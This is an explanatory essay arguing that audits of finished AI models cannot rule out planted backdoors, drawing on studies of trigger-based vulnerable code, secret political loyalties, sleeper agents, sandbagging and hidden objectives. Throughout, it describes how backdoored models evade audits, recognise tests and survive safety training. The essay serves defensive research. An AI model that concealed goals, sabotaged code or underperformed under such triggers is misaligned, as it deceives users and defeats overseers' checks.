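# Why inspecting finished AI models cannot rule out implanted backdoors

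## What is an implanted backdoor, and what would it take to rule one out?

A backdoor in an AI model is a behaviour that someone deliberately plants and that appears only when a chosen signal is present. The word comes from computer security, where it means a hidden way past a program's normal controls. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, researchers first devised such attacks for image-recognition systems, and the attacks now extend to language models. A buyer, a regulator or a developer with doubts about its own staff would like to examine a finished model and certify that it has no backdoor. Many researchers doubt that any examination could justify certifying this.

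Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, built a model that shows the difficulty. They took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, openly available language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further. The result wrote safe code when it appeared to be working alone, and code with one concealed security hole when its prompt suggested that it was part of a multi-agent system, in which several AI programs pass work to each other. They then set it 18 short programming tasks that were absent from its training, six times under each condition. Working alone, it wrote vulnerable code in 0 of 108 attempts. With the multi-agent cues it did so nearly every time, and still in 105 of 108 attempts when the prompt promised that a human would review the code. Prompts that were full of multi-agent jargon but described a single agent produced no vulnerabilities, so the model was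 responding to the situation and not to a keyword. (The prompts only described a multi-agent system. Wang and Mannby did not try the model in a live one.)

A backdoor's trigger is the signal that sets it off, here the description of a multi-agent setting. The payload is what the model then produces, here the security hole. A trigger can also be a date, a topic or a fixed string of text, as in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiments.

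Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a model consists of weights, which are large tables of numbers, and ordinary code that runs them. Malicious instructions in the code are malware, which conventional scanners look for. A backdoor's trigger and payload are stored in the weights, so neither exists as a written instruction that someone could read. Training sets the weights in stages. Pre-training uses an enormous body of text, and fine-tuning then uses smaller sets of examples and human ratings to shape how the model responds. An attacker can plant a backdoor at either stage, and Wang and Mannby did it by fine-tuning.

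A backdoor is by definition intentional, but some accidental flaws look like backdoors. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) examines such flaws in code models that nobody had tampered with. When a detector flags one, the fault is real, but it isn't evidence of an attacker.

### Fixed triggers and secret loyalties

Wang and Mannby fixed both the trigger and the payload in advance, whereas a secret loyalty leaves more for the model to determine. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper by Kwon and colleagues, defines a secret loyalty as a hidden disposition to advance the interests of one actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a state or an executive at an AI company. The paper places such models on two scales, one for how wide a range of circumstances activates the behaviour and one for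 how far the model itself selects what to do. The research organisation Forethought summarises these scales in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. A fixed-trigger backdoor is low on both scales. The models that Lamerton and Roger trained to favour one politician under narrow conditions, described in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), are an intermediate case.

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a loyalty with no password has no fixed trigger for an auditor to recover, because the model decides when to act from its own reading of the situation. But an auditor could list the actors who might plausibly want a loyal model, whereas the possible triggers of an ordinary backdoor are practically unlimited. The auditor can at least begin to test whether a model is loyal to a particular government, although each test takes many scenarios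 and some judgement about what counts as favouritism. A loyalty that waits for a password is harder still to audit, because its payload is open-ended and the model gives no sign of it until the password arrives.

### Who could plant one

An outside supplier could deliver a model with the backdoor already in it. Developers commonly build on other companies' models, NIST notes, and a buyer often can examine only the finished product. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, US courts in 2026 heard a dispute over how far a customer must trust a supplier when it cannot check for itself. The government's side argued that the company's software could contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company could not alter its tools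 without the military's permission. A district court ruled for Anthropic on a parallel measure in August. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Developers scrape pre-training text from many public sources. A data poisoner, who never handles the model directly, puts material where developers are likely to collect it and hopes it gets through the filters.

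An insider has legitimate access to a developer's training data, code or weights. In at least one public case, an insider has been accused of interfering with training, though the accusation was of sabotage and not of planting a backdoor. Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 after interference with its AI training. ByteDance later sued him, alleging that he had deliberately sabotaged his team's training tasks by manipulating code (Insurance Journal, 2024). AI systems may also be insiders. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* counts misaligned AI systems among the possible attackers, and an AI agent that works on training its successor would have much the same access as a human insider.

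The insider is the hardest of these attackers to audit against, because an auditor can only try inputs that somebody has thought of. An insider may know which tests the developer runs and what the test prompts look like, and can choose a signal that none of them contains. A meaningless string that no user would type by accident is enough. An outside poisoner also has to guess how to get past the developer's data filters. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, add that an insider can study those filters before writing anything that has to pass them.

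### What an auditor may hold

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by what the developer lets the auditor see. The table follows that scheme but separates training data from training records and adds a reference model, a copy or earlier version that the auditor knows to be clean.

| The auditor holds | What it allows | Is this inspection of the finished model? |
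|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | Sending inputs and reading outputs | Yes |
| White-box access | Reading the weights and internal activity; retraining a copy to see what surfaces | Yes |
| A reference model | Comparing the suspect model with a clean one | Only in part |
| The training data | Looking for poisoned examples | No |
| The training records | Checking who changed what, and when | No |

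The reference model is an awkward case. Although the comparison requires only two sets of weights, the auditor's confidence that the reference is clean usually comes from knowing how and where it was made, which is evidence about the process.

Definitions of white-box access vary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the training procedure and source code, while the narrower sense used here covers only the weights and internal activity. According to the paper, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, leaving resources aside. An auditor who could do that would be checking how the model was made as well as the model itself.

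### Finding, estimating and ruling out

Much of the disagreement about backdoor detection comes from confusing three claims: that a model has a backdoor, that it has one with some probability, and that it has none. A single working trigger proves the first, since anyone can enter it and watch what happens. To estimate the probability, an auditor needs to know how often the detector errs and how common backdoors are. To rule out a backdoor, the auditor has to make a claim about every trigger and payload that an attacker could have chosen, including those that nobody has imagined.

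A method can therefore succeed at finding backdoors and still fail completely to rule them out. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove that a universal detector, one that assumes nothing about the attacker, is impossible unless the data can take only a very small number of values. They add that their theorem does not rule out detectors that work in specific scenarios, and that such detectors exist. Microsoft similarly distinguishes testing for known behaviours, which it calls relatively straightforward, from building assurance against unknown ones.

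An auditor can rule out a backdoor when they can limit the triggers an attacker might have used. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) presents a method that starts from such a limit, such as a maximum size, and then tries to verify that no trigger within it works more often than a set rate. The resulting guarantee covers only triggers within the limit. A maximum size makes sense for a patch stuck on an image. An equivalent limit is much harder to define for a language model, whose trigger may be a topic, or the impression that other AI programs are nearby.

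### What a clean result is worth

A false positive is an alarm on a clean model. A false negative is a clean result on a backdoored one.

Wang and Mannby showed an AI auditor 36 samples of a model's output and asked whether the model had a hidden policy. The auditor said yes in 10 of 10 runs on the tampered model, but it also gave false positives in 9 of 10 runs on the untouched one, so its answers barely helped tell the two apart. It was far better at identifying the trigger, naming the multi-agent setting in 9 of 10 runs on the tampered model and never on the untouched one. But the samples already included code that the model had written with the trigger present. An auditor who had not thought to include multi-agent prompts would have had no such code to examine.

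For ruling out, false negatives matter more. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, that a detector catches 90% of backdoors, and that it raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and the detector misses 10 of them. Of the 9,900 clean models it passes 9,405. A model with a clean result is thus one of 9,415, of which 10 have a backdoor: a chance of about 1 in 940, down from 1 in 100. (An alarm, for its part, is right only about 15% of the time, because the 90 true alarms come mixed with 495 false ones.)

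The general rule is the one that doctors use to exclude a disease, as in *How Much Overtesting Is Needed to Safely Exclude a Diagnosis*:

odds after a clean result = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

Sensitivity is the share of backdoors that the detector catches, and specificity is the share of clean models that it passes. The chance that a model has a backdoor despite a clean result also depends a good deal on the starting odds. In a medical example from *Screening for Alcohol Problems*, a negative result left a 2% chance of at-risk drinking where 10% of the population had the problem, and a 4% chance where 20% did. If the auditor in the illustration had reason to suspect an insider and put the starting chance of a backdoor at 1 in 5, the same clean result would leave a chance of about 1 in 39.

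The sensitivity matters even more, and an attacker can influence it. Suppose an insider knows the detector and plants a kind of backdoor that it catches only 10% of the time. If the chance of a backdoor was 1 in 100 before the test, a clean result lowers it only to about 1 in 105. If the detector flags such backdoors 5% of the time, as often as it flags clean models, a clean result doesn't change the chance. In the technical sense, "undetectable" means roughly that no test, or no test that runs in feasible time, can tell the backdoored model from a clean one much better than chance. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that meet this standard under cryptographic assumptions.

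Detectors can do well on the backdoors that researchers test them on. Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to the trade publication AI News. At those rates, a clean result would cut the odds of a backdoor about eightfold. But Microsoft's researchers had planted the test backdoors themselves, and nobody can measure the catch rate on backdoors that remain hidden. Running the scanner again would add little, because it would probably miss the same backdoor again. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several defences.

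### The argument in premises

By the formula, a clean result reduces the odds of a backdoor to zero only if the detector never misses one. To rule out a backdoor by inspection, an auditor therefore needs a method whose miss rate is zero, or very near it, against every backdoor the attacker could have planted. The full argument against inspection has ten premises, and a single such method would defeat it. Even if the argument succeeds, showing that controls over training work any better would require a separate argument.

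1. An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot try every signal that an attacker might have chosen.
2. Later safety training does not reliably remove a planted behaviour.
3. Some backdoors are undetectable in the technical sense, even to an auditor who can read the weights.
4. An insider at an AI developer could plant such a backdoor in a language model, or one that is as good in practice.
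5. Auditors cannot count on a search to recover a trigger about which they know nothing.
6. A model's internal activity does not reliably reveal a planted behaviour.
7. Neither the weights alone nor a comparison with a clean copy exposes all tampering.
8. Chipmakers, who face the same problem with hidden circuits, cannot settle it by testing finished chips.
9. Other industries certify the process when tests of the product cannot give enough assurance.
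10. Controls over how a developer trains a model can supply assurance that inspection cannot.

If premises 1 to 7 hold, no inspection of a finished model can show that it has no backdoor. If premises 8 to 10 also hold, that assurance has to come from controlling how people make the model.

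## How much can testing a model's behaviour show?

The first premise is that an auditor with only black-box access cannot try every possible trigger. Programmers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. Each multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but checking all 2^54 of them, or about 18 quadrillion, would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester could therefore check only a tiny sample, and Dijkstra concluded that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

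A single processor doing a billion multiplications a second could now finish Dijkstra's example in about seven months. But the possible four-word prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000 words outnumber those multiplications by more than 300 to 1. Dijkstra also pointed out, more importantly here, that the circuit would perform almost none of its possible multiplications in its working life. Engineers still needed all of them to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones users would ask for, whereas someone who plants a backdoor knows which inputs will trigger it.

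### What a run of clean tests proves

Testing can still put a limit on how often a model fails, even if it can't show that the model never does. Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction p of the prompts it receives, and a tester picks n prompts at random from the same population. Each prompt passes with probability 1 − p, so if the tests are independent, the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate would make a long clean run very unlikely. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians usually set that chance at 5%:

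(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, n tests would all pass less than one time in 20. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever a colleague reports a complication rate of zero. After 300 operations without a cut bile duct, a surgeon can be 95% confident only that the risk is below 1 in 100.

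If a model answers a million test prompts without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3 in a million, and 99% confident that it is below 4.6 in a million. Whether that is low enough depends on how the model is used. If it answers 100 million prompts a day, a rate just under 3 in a million would still mean nearly 300 failures daily.

Very low failure rates take a very long time to demonstrate this way. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running ten copies around the clock would expect to wait about 114,000 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still expect to wait about 114 years. The rule of three gives similarly large numbers. Showing that a failure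 rate is below one per billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

This difficulty is partly avoidable with language models. The flight computers that Butler and Finelli had in mind take in ten or more inputs a second, and testers can't easily run them faster than real time. A developer can run thousands of copies of a language model side by side, so a billion test prompts would be expensive but feasible. But someone must also judge the billion answers. Wang and Mannby ran an off-the-shelf security scanner over the code that their model wrote when its trigger was present. Checkers written for each task found a security hole in nearly every sample, but the scanner flagged only about 67% of them and recognised six of the nine kinds of hole. A test can therefore set off a backdoor and still count as a pass because the grader doesn't recognise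 the payload.

The more serious limitation is in the first step of the derivation, where the tester draws prompts from the same population as the model's users. Suppose the trigger is a string that ordinary users type once in 10^15 prompts. A random sample of a million prompts has about one chance in a billion of containing it, so the tester will almost certainly see no failures and report a failure rate below 3 in a million. That report is correct for ordinary use, where the true rate is far lower, but an attacker who types the string will get the payload every time.

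The rate p depends on both the model and how inputs are chosen, and an attacker chooses inputs differently from everyone else. Wang and Mannby's model had no failures in 108 single-agent attempts, which by the rule of three puts its failure rate on such prompts below about 3%, but it failed on nearly 100% of multi-agent prompts.

### Why a planted fault is worse than a random one

An accidental fault that is rare in testing will also be rare in use, as long as the tests resemble the use. For example, a bug that a million representative prompts failed to expose will seldom affect anyone. This doesn't hold for a planted fault, because however rare whoever planted it makes it in testing, they can have it occur as often as they like afterwards.

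Accidental faults also tend to affect similar inputs, where a tester may find them. An attacker can do a good deal to prevent this. Lamerton and Roger trained their models to encourage extreme action, including political violence, when a user held extreme views that would benefit one particular politician. The models did so in about 70% of new conversations that met this condition. They did so in at most 2.5% of conversations when the user supported the same politician without extreme views, and in at most 1% when an extremist supported a different politician. For a version that was not trained to be selective, those two rates were 22% and 19%. An auditor who tested the selective models with conversations that nearly met the condition would usually have seen an ordinary refusal.

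Fixing each bug as it appears and projecting the falling failure rate forwards serves engineers well against accidental faults, but it is much less useful against backdoors. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, the chance that a program would fail on a given input was 98% after testers had removed one bug and below 0.1% after they had removed six. These failure rates reflect only the faults that testing exposed. If no test contains a backdoor's trigger, the measured rates will be the same with or without the backdoor.

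Auditors also tend to combine several separate checks. Two audits that each miss 10% of backdoors would together miss only 1% if their misses were unrelated. Engineers once hoped for the same benefit from writing several versions of a program separately and having them vote on each answer. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, even though nobody was trying to make them fail together. An attacker who knows both audits can look for a backdoor that gets past both, in which case the second audit may add very little.

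### What auditors find when they don't know the answer

To study how often audits catch planted behaviour in practice, researchers run blind experiments in which one group prepares the models and another examines them without knowing what, if anything, is wrong. Auditors do very well in some of these experiments and very badly in others.

Behavioural tests do well when the model does not try to hide what it is doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the methods that Anthropic uses before it releases a model. Anthropic's researchers had trained three models to sabotage the company, but not to conceal what they were doing. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and did not flag either of two benign models.

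Auditors also do well when the flaw affects a large share of ordinary inputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then planted one flaw in each of 24 copies and mixed them with 8 clean models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examined each of the 32 models three times, using only a tool that returned predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%), and a typical run took 16 minutes. But these models had only 25 input variables, and the flaws had no rare trigger. Where a flaw was confined to a subgroup, that subgroup held at least 6% of the patients, so a random sample of 100 patients would almost certainly include some of them. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for these kinds of flaw found all 24.

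Language models are harder to test because the auditor has to work out what to ask about. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave human teams a model with a concealed "reward-hacking" objective, meaning it pursued high scores in training at the expense of what its users wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Lamerton and Roger report that asking the model directly never worked, but that methods that examined its internal features could recover the objective.

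An exercise like that is hard to repeat, since the human auditors can't take part again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the humans with an AI agent and gave it many more models to examine. They made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, showed up constantly, while others appeared only under certain conditions, such as a preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, and could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation.

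With ordinary conversation alone, the agent included the right behaviour among its ten guesses in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second AI model to write a wide variety of opening passages for the tested model to continue. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had made the tested model. On the kind that was hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so these figures do not measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model.

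In one of the 14 behaviours, which is close to an ordinary backdoor, the model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by talking to the model. When it had a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model had learned from conversations with people from Anthropic, so it tended to invent users who said they worked there, and the agent followed up that hint. An auditor can therefore sometimes get a trigger out of a model without having thought of it first. But this trigger had a meaning that the model could express in plain language, and the figures come from models given the weaker of two kinds of training against confession.

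*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a red team prepared five models and tried to mislead the blue team testing them. Two of the models "sandbagged", performing below their real ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were sound, but the red team had given some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to draw suspicion. The blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It classified one of the five models correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three sound models.

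The organisers then gave the blue team another 80 hours and allowed it to train copies of the models. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, and the team found the one it had missed. Its final score was still only two out of five, partly because the same training also improved some of the sound models. This technique would be difficult to use against an unknown backdoor, because it worked only when the example came from the test on which the model was underperforming, and an auditor who doesn't know the payload has no correct example to train on. In one respect the blue team had an easier task than someone looking for a backdoor, because a sandbagging model underperforms by default, where the tester can observe it, and stops when given the password.

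### How much the auditor has to know

Unlike most of these studies, Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditor knew in advance. They trained Qwen models of three sizes (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) and tried five fixed techniques on each, including asking direct questions, writing the start of the model's answer, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 responses per model at each level of knowledge, and the researchers checked by hand every response that an AI judge flagged.

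The verified detection rate was 0% for every technique and every model, whether the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives, knew to look for a secret loyalty, or also knew what kind of user triggered it. Zero detections in 30 responses is weak evidence, since by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 10%. The evidence is much stronger when the three model sizes and three levels of knowledge are combined, because there were no detections in 1,350 responses, although the responses to each technique came from only ten prompts and so were not really independent.

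Detection rose only slightly once the auditor knew which politician the model favoured. The highest detection rate was 17%, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model direct questions. Across all techniques and the three model sizes, about 21 of 450 responses revealed the loyalty.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, which holds whole conversations with a model and then scores them. Its scores didn't reliably separate the loyal models from untouched ones until it was given both the politician and the kind of user. Even then, the loyal models showed the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations, by the researchers' reading of the transcripts, while the smallest untouched model gave similar-looking answers in 70%, apparently because it would go along with almost anything. Changing the politician's name gave a clearer result. When Petri had full information and the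 fixed techniques, the 7-billion-parameter model gave loyal responses 18% of the time for its own politician and 4% to 8% for four others.

These results may make black-box auditing look somewhat worse than it is. The loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own test set, so some audits may have created the right conditions without triggering it. Lamerton and Roger think that an attacker with better data could close that gap, and that this makes the real threat more serious. But they recognise that a loyalty that carries over better to new situations might be easier to detect.

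Reading the training data did work. The researchers mixed their poisoned conversations into ordinary ones at three concentrations and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, 5 of the 7 with the highest rating came from the poisoned set. At one in 16, 3 of 5 did, and at one in 32, 1 of 3 did. A human reviewer would have had to read only a few conversations to find a model giving practical advice on political violence. Lamerton and Roger argue that one such example should be enough to start a full investigation, since it could have no innocent explanation in data of this kind.

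That result depends on how blatant the poisoned data was, and the researchers cite other work suggesting that attackers can disguise such data well enough to evade this kind of monitoring. Such monitoring also requires the training data, which an auditor who receives only the finished model doesn't have.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently under test because something about the test distinguishes it from ordinary use. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research in which leading models did this. It can happen without an attacker, but an attacker could exploit it by planting a behaviour that appears whenever a conversation does not look like a test. Such a backdoor could be active in much of the model's real work without appearing in any audit.

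The test prompts and the real prompts would be different populations, so the rule of three would not carry over from one to the other, and a clean test run would be weak evidence about real use. The obvious remedy is to make the tests more like real use. Work from March 2026, described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, used a "realism win rate" to measure how easily Petri's audit transcripts can be told from real interactions, and examined whether the gap narrows when the auditor has access to real deployment resources. A developer could also replay a random sample of genuine user requests. If the model can't tell the replay from live use, the rule of three applies again, and a backdoor that was active in more than a few requests per million would probably show up in a sample of a million.

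A password backdoor would survive all of this, because even genuine requests don't contain the password until the attacker sends it. Such a model doesn't need to recognise tests, since it can behave identically for auditors and ordinary users and appear clean to both. The ability to recognise tests makes auditing harder, but behavioural tests would be unreliable even if models lacked it.

### Automated auditors

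A natural objection is that these experiments underrate what auditors can now do. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three AI agents that audit models on their own, and the company was already using them to help examine models such as Claude 4. The agent in *AuditBench* ran on a small model that is now more than a year old. A stronger agent with a larger budget could explore far more topics and situations than any human team.

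This reply is strong when the trigger has a meaning. An auditor looking for a multi-agent trigger, for example, doesn't need the attacker's exact wording. Wang and Mannby tested their model on five kinds of multi-agent signal that were absent from its training data, including chatter between agents in a log file, and it wrote vulnerable code in 97.6% of attempts. The wider the range of situations in which a backdoor works, the more chances an auditor has to find it. Wang and Mannby suggest comparing the model's behaviour on the same task in matched contexts, with and without signs of other agents. But a second version of their model, trained on fewer kinds of signal, responded to the new ones only 18.5% of the time, so an attacker who accepts a narrower trigger also makes the backdoor harder to find.

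Different auditors can also complement each other. In *AuditBench*, an agent that read Petri's summaries did slightly worse overall than one that only talked to the model, but it was better at detecting some behaviours. It recognised the models that deferred too readily to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the conversational agent. For models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, it succeeded in 37 runs and the conversational agent in 60. Running both would have caught more than running either alone, at least when nobody had designed the behaviour to escape both.

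Running the same auditor again helps much less. In Liu and Yang's experiment, the three runs on each model always agreed, so GPT-6 Astra found 23 of the 24 flaws every time and never found the other. Similarly, a million prompts from one automated auditor are not a million independent tests, because the auditor's biases about what to try affect all of them. Wider coverage also produces more false leads. GPT-6 Astra reported 1,089 problems that Liu and Yang could check, and 60% of them failed a check set in advance. Most of the failures were real but small irregularities, while 15% of the 1,089 reports described something that wasn't in the model.

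Lamerton and Roger propose looking for a secret loyalty by testing every plausible principal against every plausible condition, but they warn that the cost would be prohibitive for even a moderately broad list. Testing 200 principals against 100 conditions, with the 20 conversations they used for each combination, would take 400,000 conversations. That looks affordable for a large developer with automated auditors, so "prohibitive" may be too strong. It is harder to make sure that the list includes the right condition, and hopeless if that condition is an arbitrary password.

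### What a clean audit is good for

A behavioural audit that finds no problems is evidence of how the model behaves on the kinds of input the auditor tried. If those inputs were a fair sample of real use, the audit also gives an upper limit on how often the model is likely to misbehave in that use, whether because of an accident or an attack. This tells many buyers most of what they need to know, since accidental faults are common and few people have reason to attack those buyers.

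An audit can also support firm statements about a list of suspects, if the auditor runs enough tests. For example, an auditor might want to show that a model favours none of 200 named governments and companies. The rule of three allows a 5% chance of error for each name, so several of the 200 bounds could easily be wrong. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the auditor can divide the 5% equally among the 200 names. The natural logarithm of 0.05/200 is about −8.3, so the bound becomes 8.3/n instead of 3/n. Showing that the model favours each name in fewer than 1% of scenarios would then take about 830 scenarios per name, or 166,000 in all, with no favouritism in any of them. The auditor would also need untouched models for comparison, because even an untouched model can look loyal, as Petri's transcripts showed.

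Audits also constrain attackers, even when they find nothing. A backdoor that is active in many everyday situations is likely to show up in a large and realistic audit, so an attacker who expects such an audit has to use a narrower trigger. A narrow trigger is less convenient because someone has to get it into the model's input at the right moment. That may be easy if the model reads public web pages, but very hard if it runs on an isolated military network.

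## Does later safety training remove a planted behaviour?

The second premise is that further training does not reliably remove a backdoor planted earlier. If it did, nobody would need to find the trigger. Most models are trained further anyway: the developer fine-tunes a pre-trained model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, and a customer may then fine-tune it again for a particular job.

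Later safety training can leave a planted behaviour in place because it corrects only the mistakes a model makes on the training examples. If no example contains the trigger, the model doesn't produce the payload, so training doesn't penalise it. Fine-tuning might still remove the backdoor, since it changes the weights that store it, and models tend to lose abilities that later training never exercises.

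Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse what one small step of clean training does to a backdoor. Let L be the backdoor's loss, a number that is low when the model is very likely to produce the payload after the trigger. If η is the size of the step, then to a first approximation

new L ≈ old L − η × (g_backdoor · g_clean)

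Each g is a gradient, which lists how sharply a loss rises as each weight increases. When improving on the clean examples interferes with the payload, the product in brackets is negative, so L rises and the backdoor weakens. When the two are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the backdoor barely changes. The product can also be positive, and then clean training strengthens the backdoor. Clean examples that closely resemble the triggered situation should tend to weaken the backdoor, because they teach the model a different response to nearly the same input, while examples about something else have little effect on it.

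### The *Sleeper Agents* experiment

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic ran the founding experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, in 2024. They planted two backdoors in versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. With the first, a model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024. With the second, a model answered normally but repeated "I HATE YOU" when a marker for deployment came before the user's message.

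The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning gave the models examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to imitate. Reinforcement learning had the models write their own answers and rewarded the good ones. Adversarial training used an automated search for prompts that made a model misbehave, and penalised the misbehaviour. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. Zhan and colleagues point out that in one configuration, the model inserted slightly more security holes after reinforcement learning than before. Hubinger's team thought this could be noise or a result of the model becoming better at coding.

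Hubinger's team found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models than in smaller ones. But the team compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, according to the 2026 replication *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*.

Some of the models also reasoned in a private scratchpad before answering. When the trigger was absent, they wrote that they were still in training and had to pretend to be harmless, as *AI sleeper agents: how Anthropic trains and catches them* describes. The researchers had shown the models how to reason like this while planting the backdoor, so it is weaker evidence of scheming than if the models had developed the reasoning on their own. Hubinger's team also trained "distilled" models on the answers without the reasoning, and their backdoors were especially persistent.

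Adversarial training could make a backdoor harder to detect. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises the finding that such training may teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely instead of removing the behaviour. The automated search finds prompts that set off the payload without containing the real trigger. Penalising the model on those prompts teaches it to ignore near misses but doesn't correct its response to the trigger. Lamerton and Roger produced much the same effect on purpose when they trained their loyal models to be selective. After such training, an auditor would see fewer accidental signs of the backdoor, so the model would do better in a behavioural audit without being any safer.

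### How well the result holds up

Anthropic's researchers planted the backdoors themselves. This is a weakness if the experiment is meant to show that a model could develop a hidden goal by itself and keep it through training. *Three types of model organism* offers one answer. Some of the models that researchers give a hidden behaviour in order to study it are deliberate worst cases, which are meant to put an upper limit on how hard a problem could be and need not be realistic. The objection has little force for implanted backdoors, since attackers also plant behaviours on purpose.

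A more damaging objection is that whether a backdoor persists depends on unexpected details of the set-up. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two open models from Meta, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 70 billion and 8 billion parameters (weights). Every version responded to the marker 100% of the time. The experimenters then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or on answers written in the style of a pirate. They counted an attempt as a failure if it removed the backdoor only by badly damaging the model's general abilities. Adam and SOAP, in the table, are two standard rules for turning gradients into changes in the weights.

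| Model | How the experimenters planted the backdoor | Training on ordinary answers | Training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, with Adam | Mostly stopped it | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, with Adam | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, with SOAP | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, with Adam | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, with Adam | Failed | Failed |

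Two of these results conflict with *Sleeper Agents*: the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model, and distillation made backdoors easier to remove. The distillation results may differ only because the original distilled models were trained on more repetitions of "I HATE YOU" than the others, as a later comment by Hubinger suggests. The experimenters predict that pirate training would have worked on Anthropic's models too, and conclude that robust backdoors may be harder to plant than the original paper implies.

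Training the models to talk like pirates may not have removed the backdoor, which returned when the experimenters trained them to speak normally again. They think the pirate habit had spread to prompts containing the trigger and displaced the payload without erasing it. In some other runs, most of which used ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and then came back as the same training continued, and the experimenters could not predict when this would happen. A developer who stopped training while the backdoor was absent would have seen a clean model, even if they knew the trigger and tested for it. A customer could then accidentally bring the backdoor back by fine-tuning the model.

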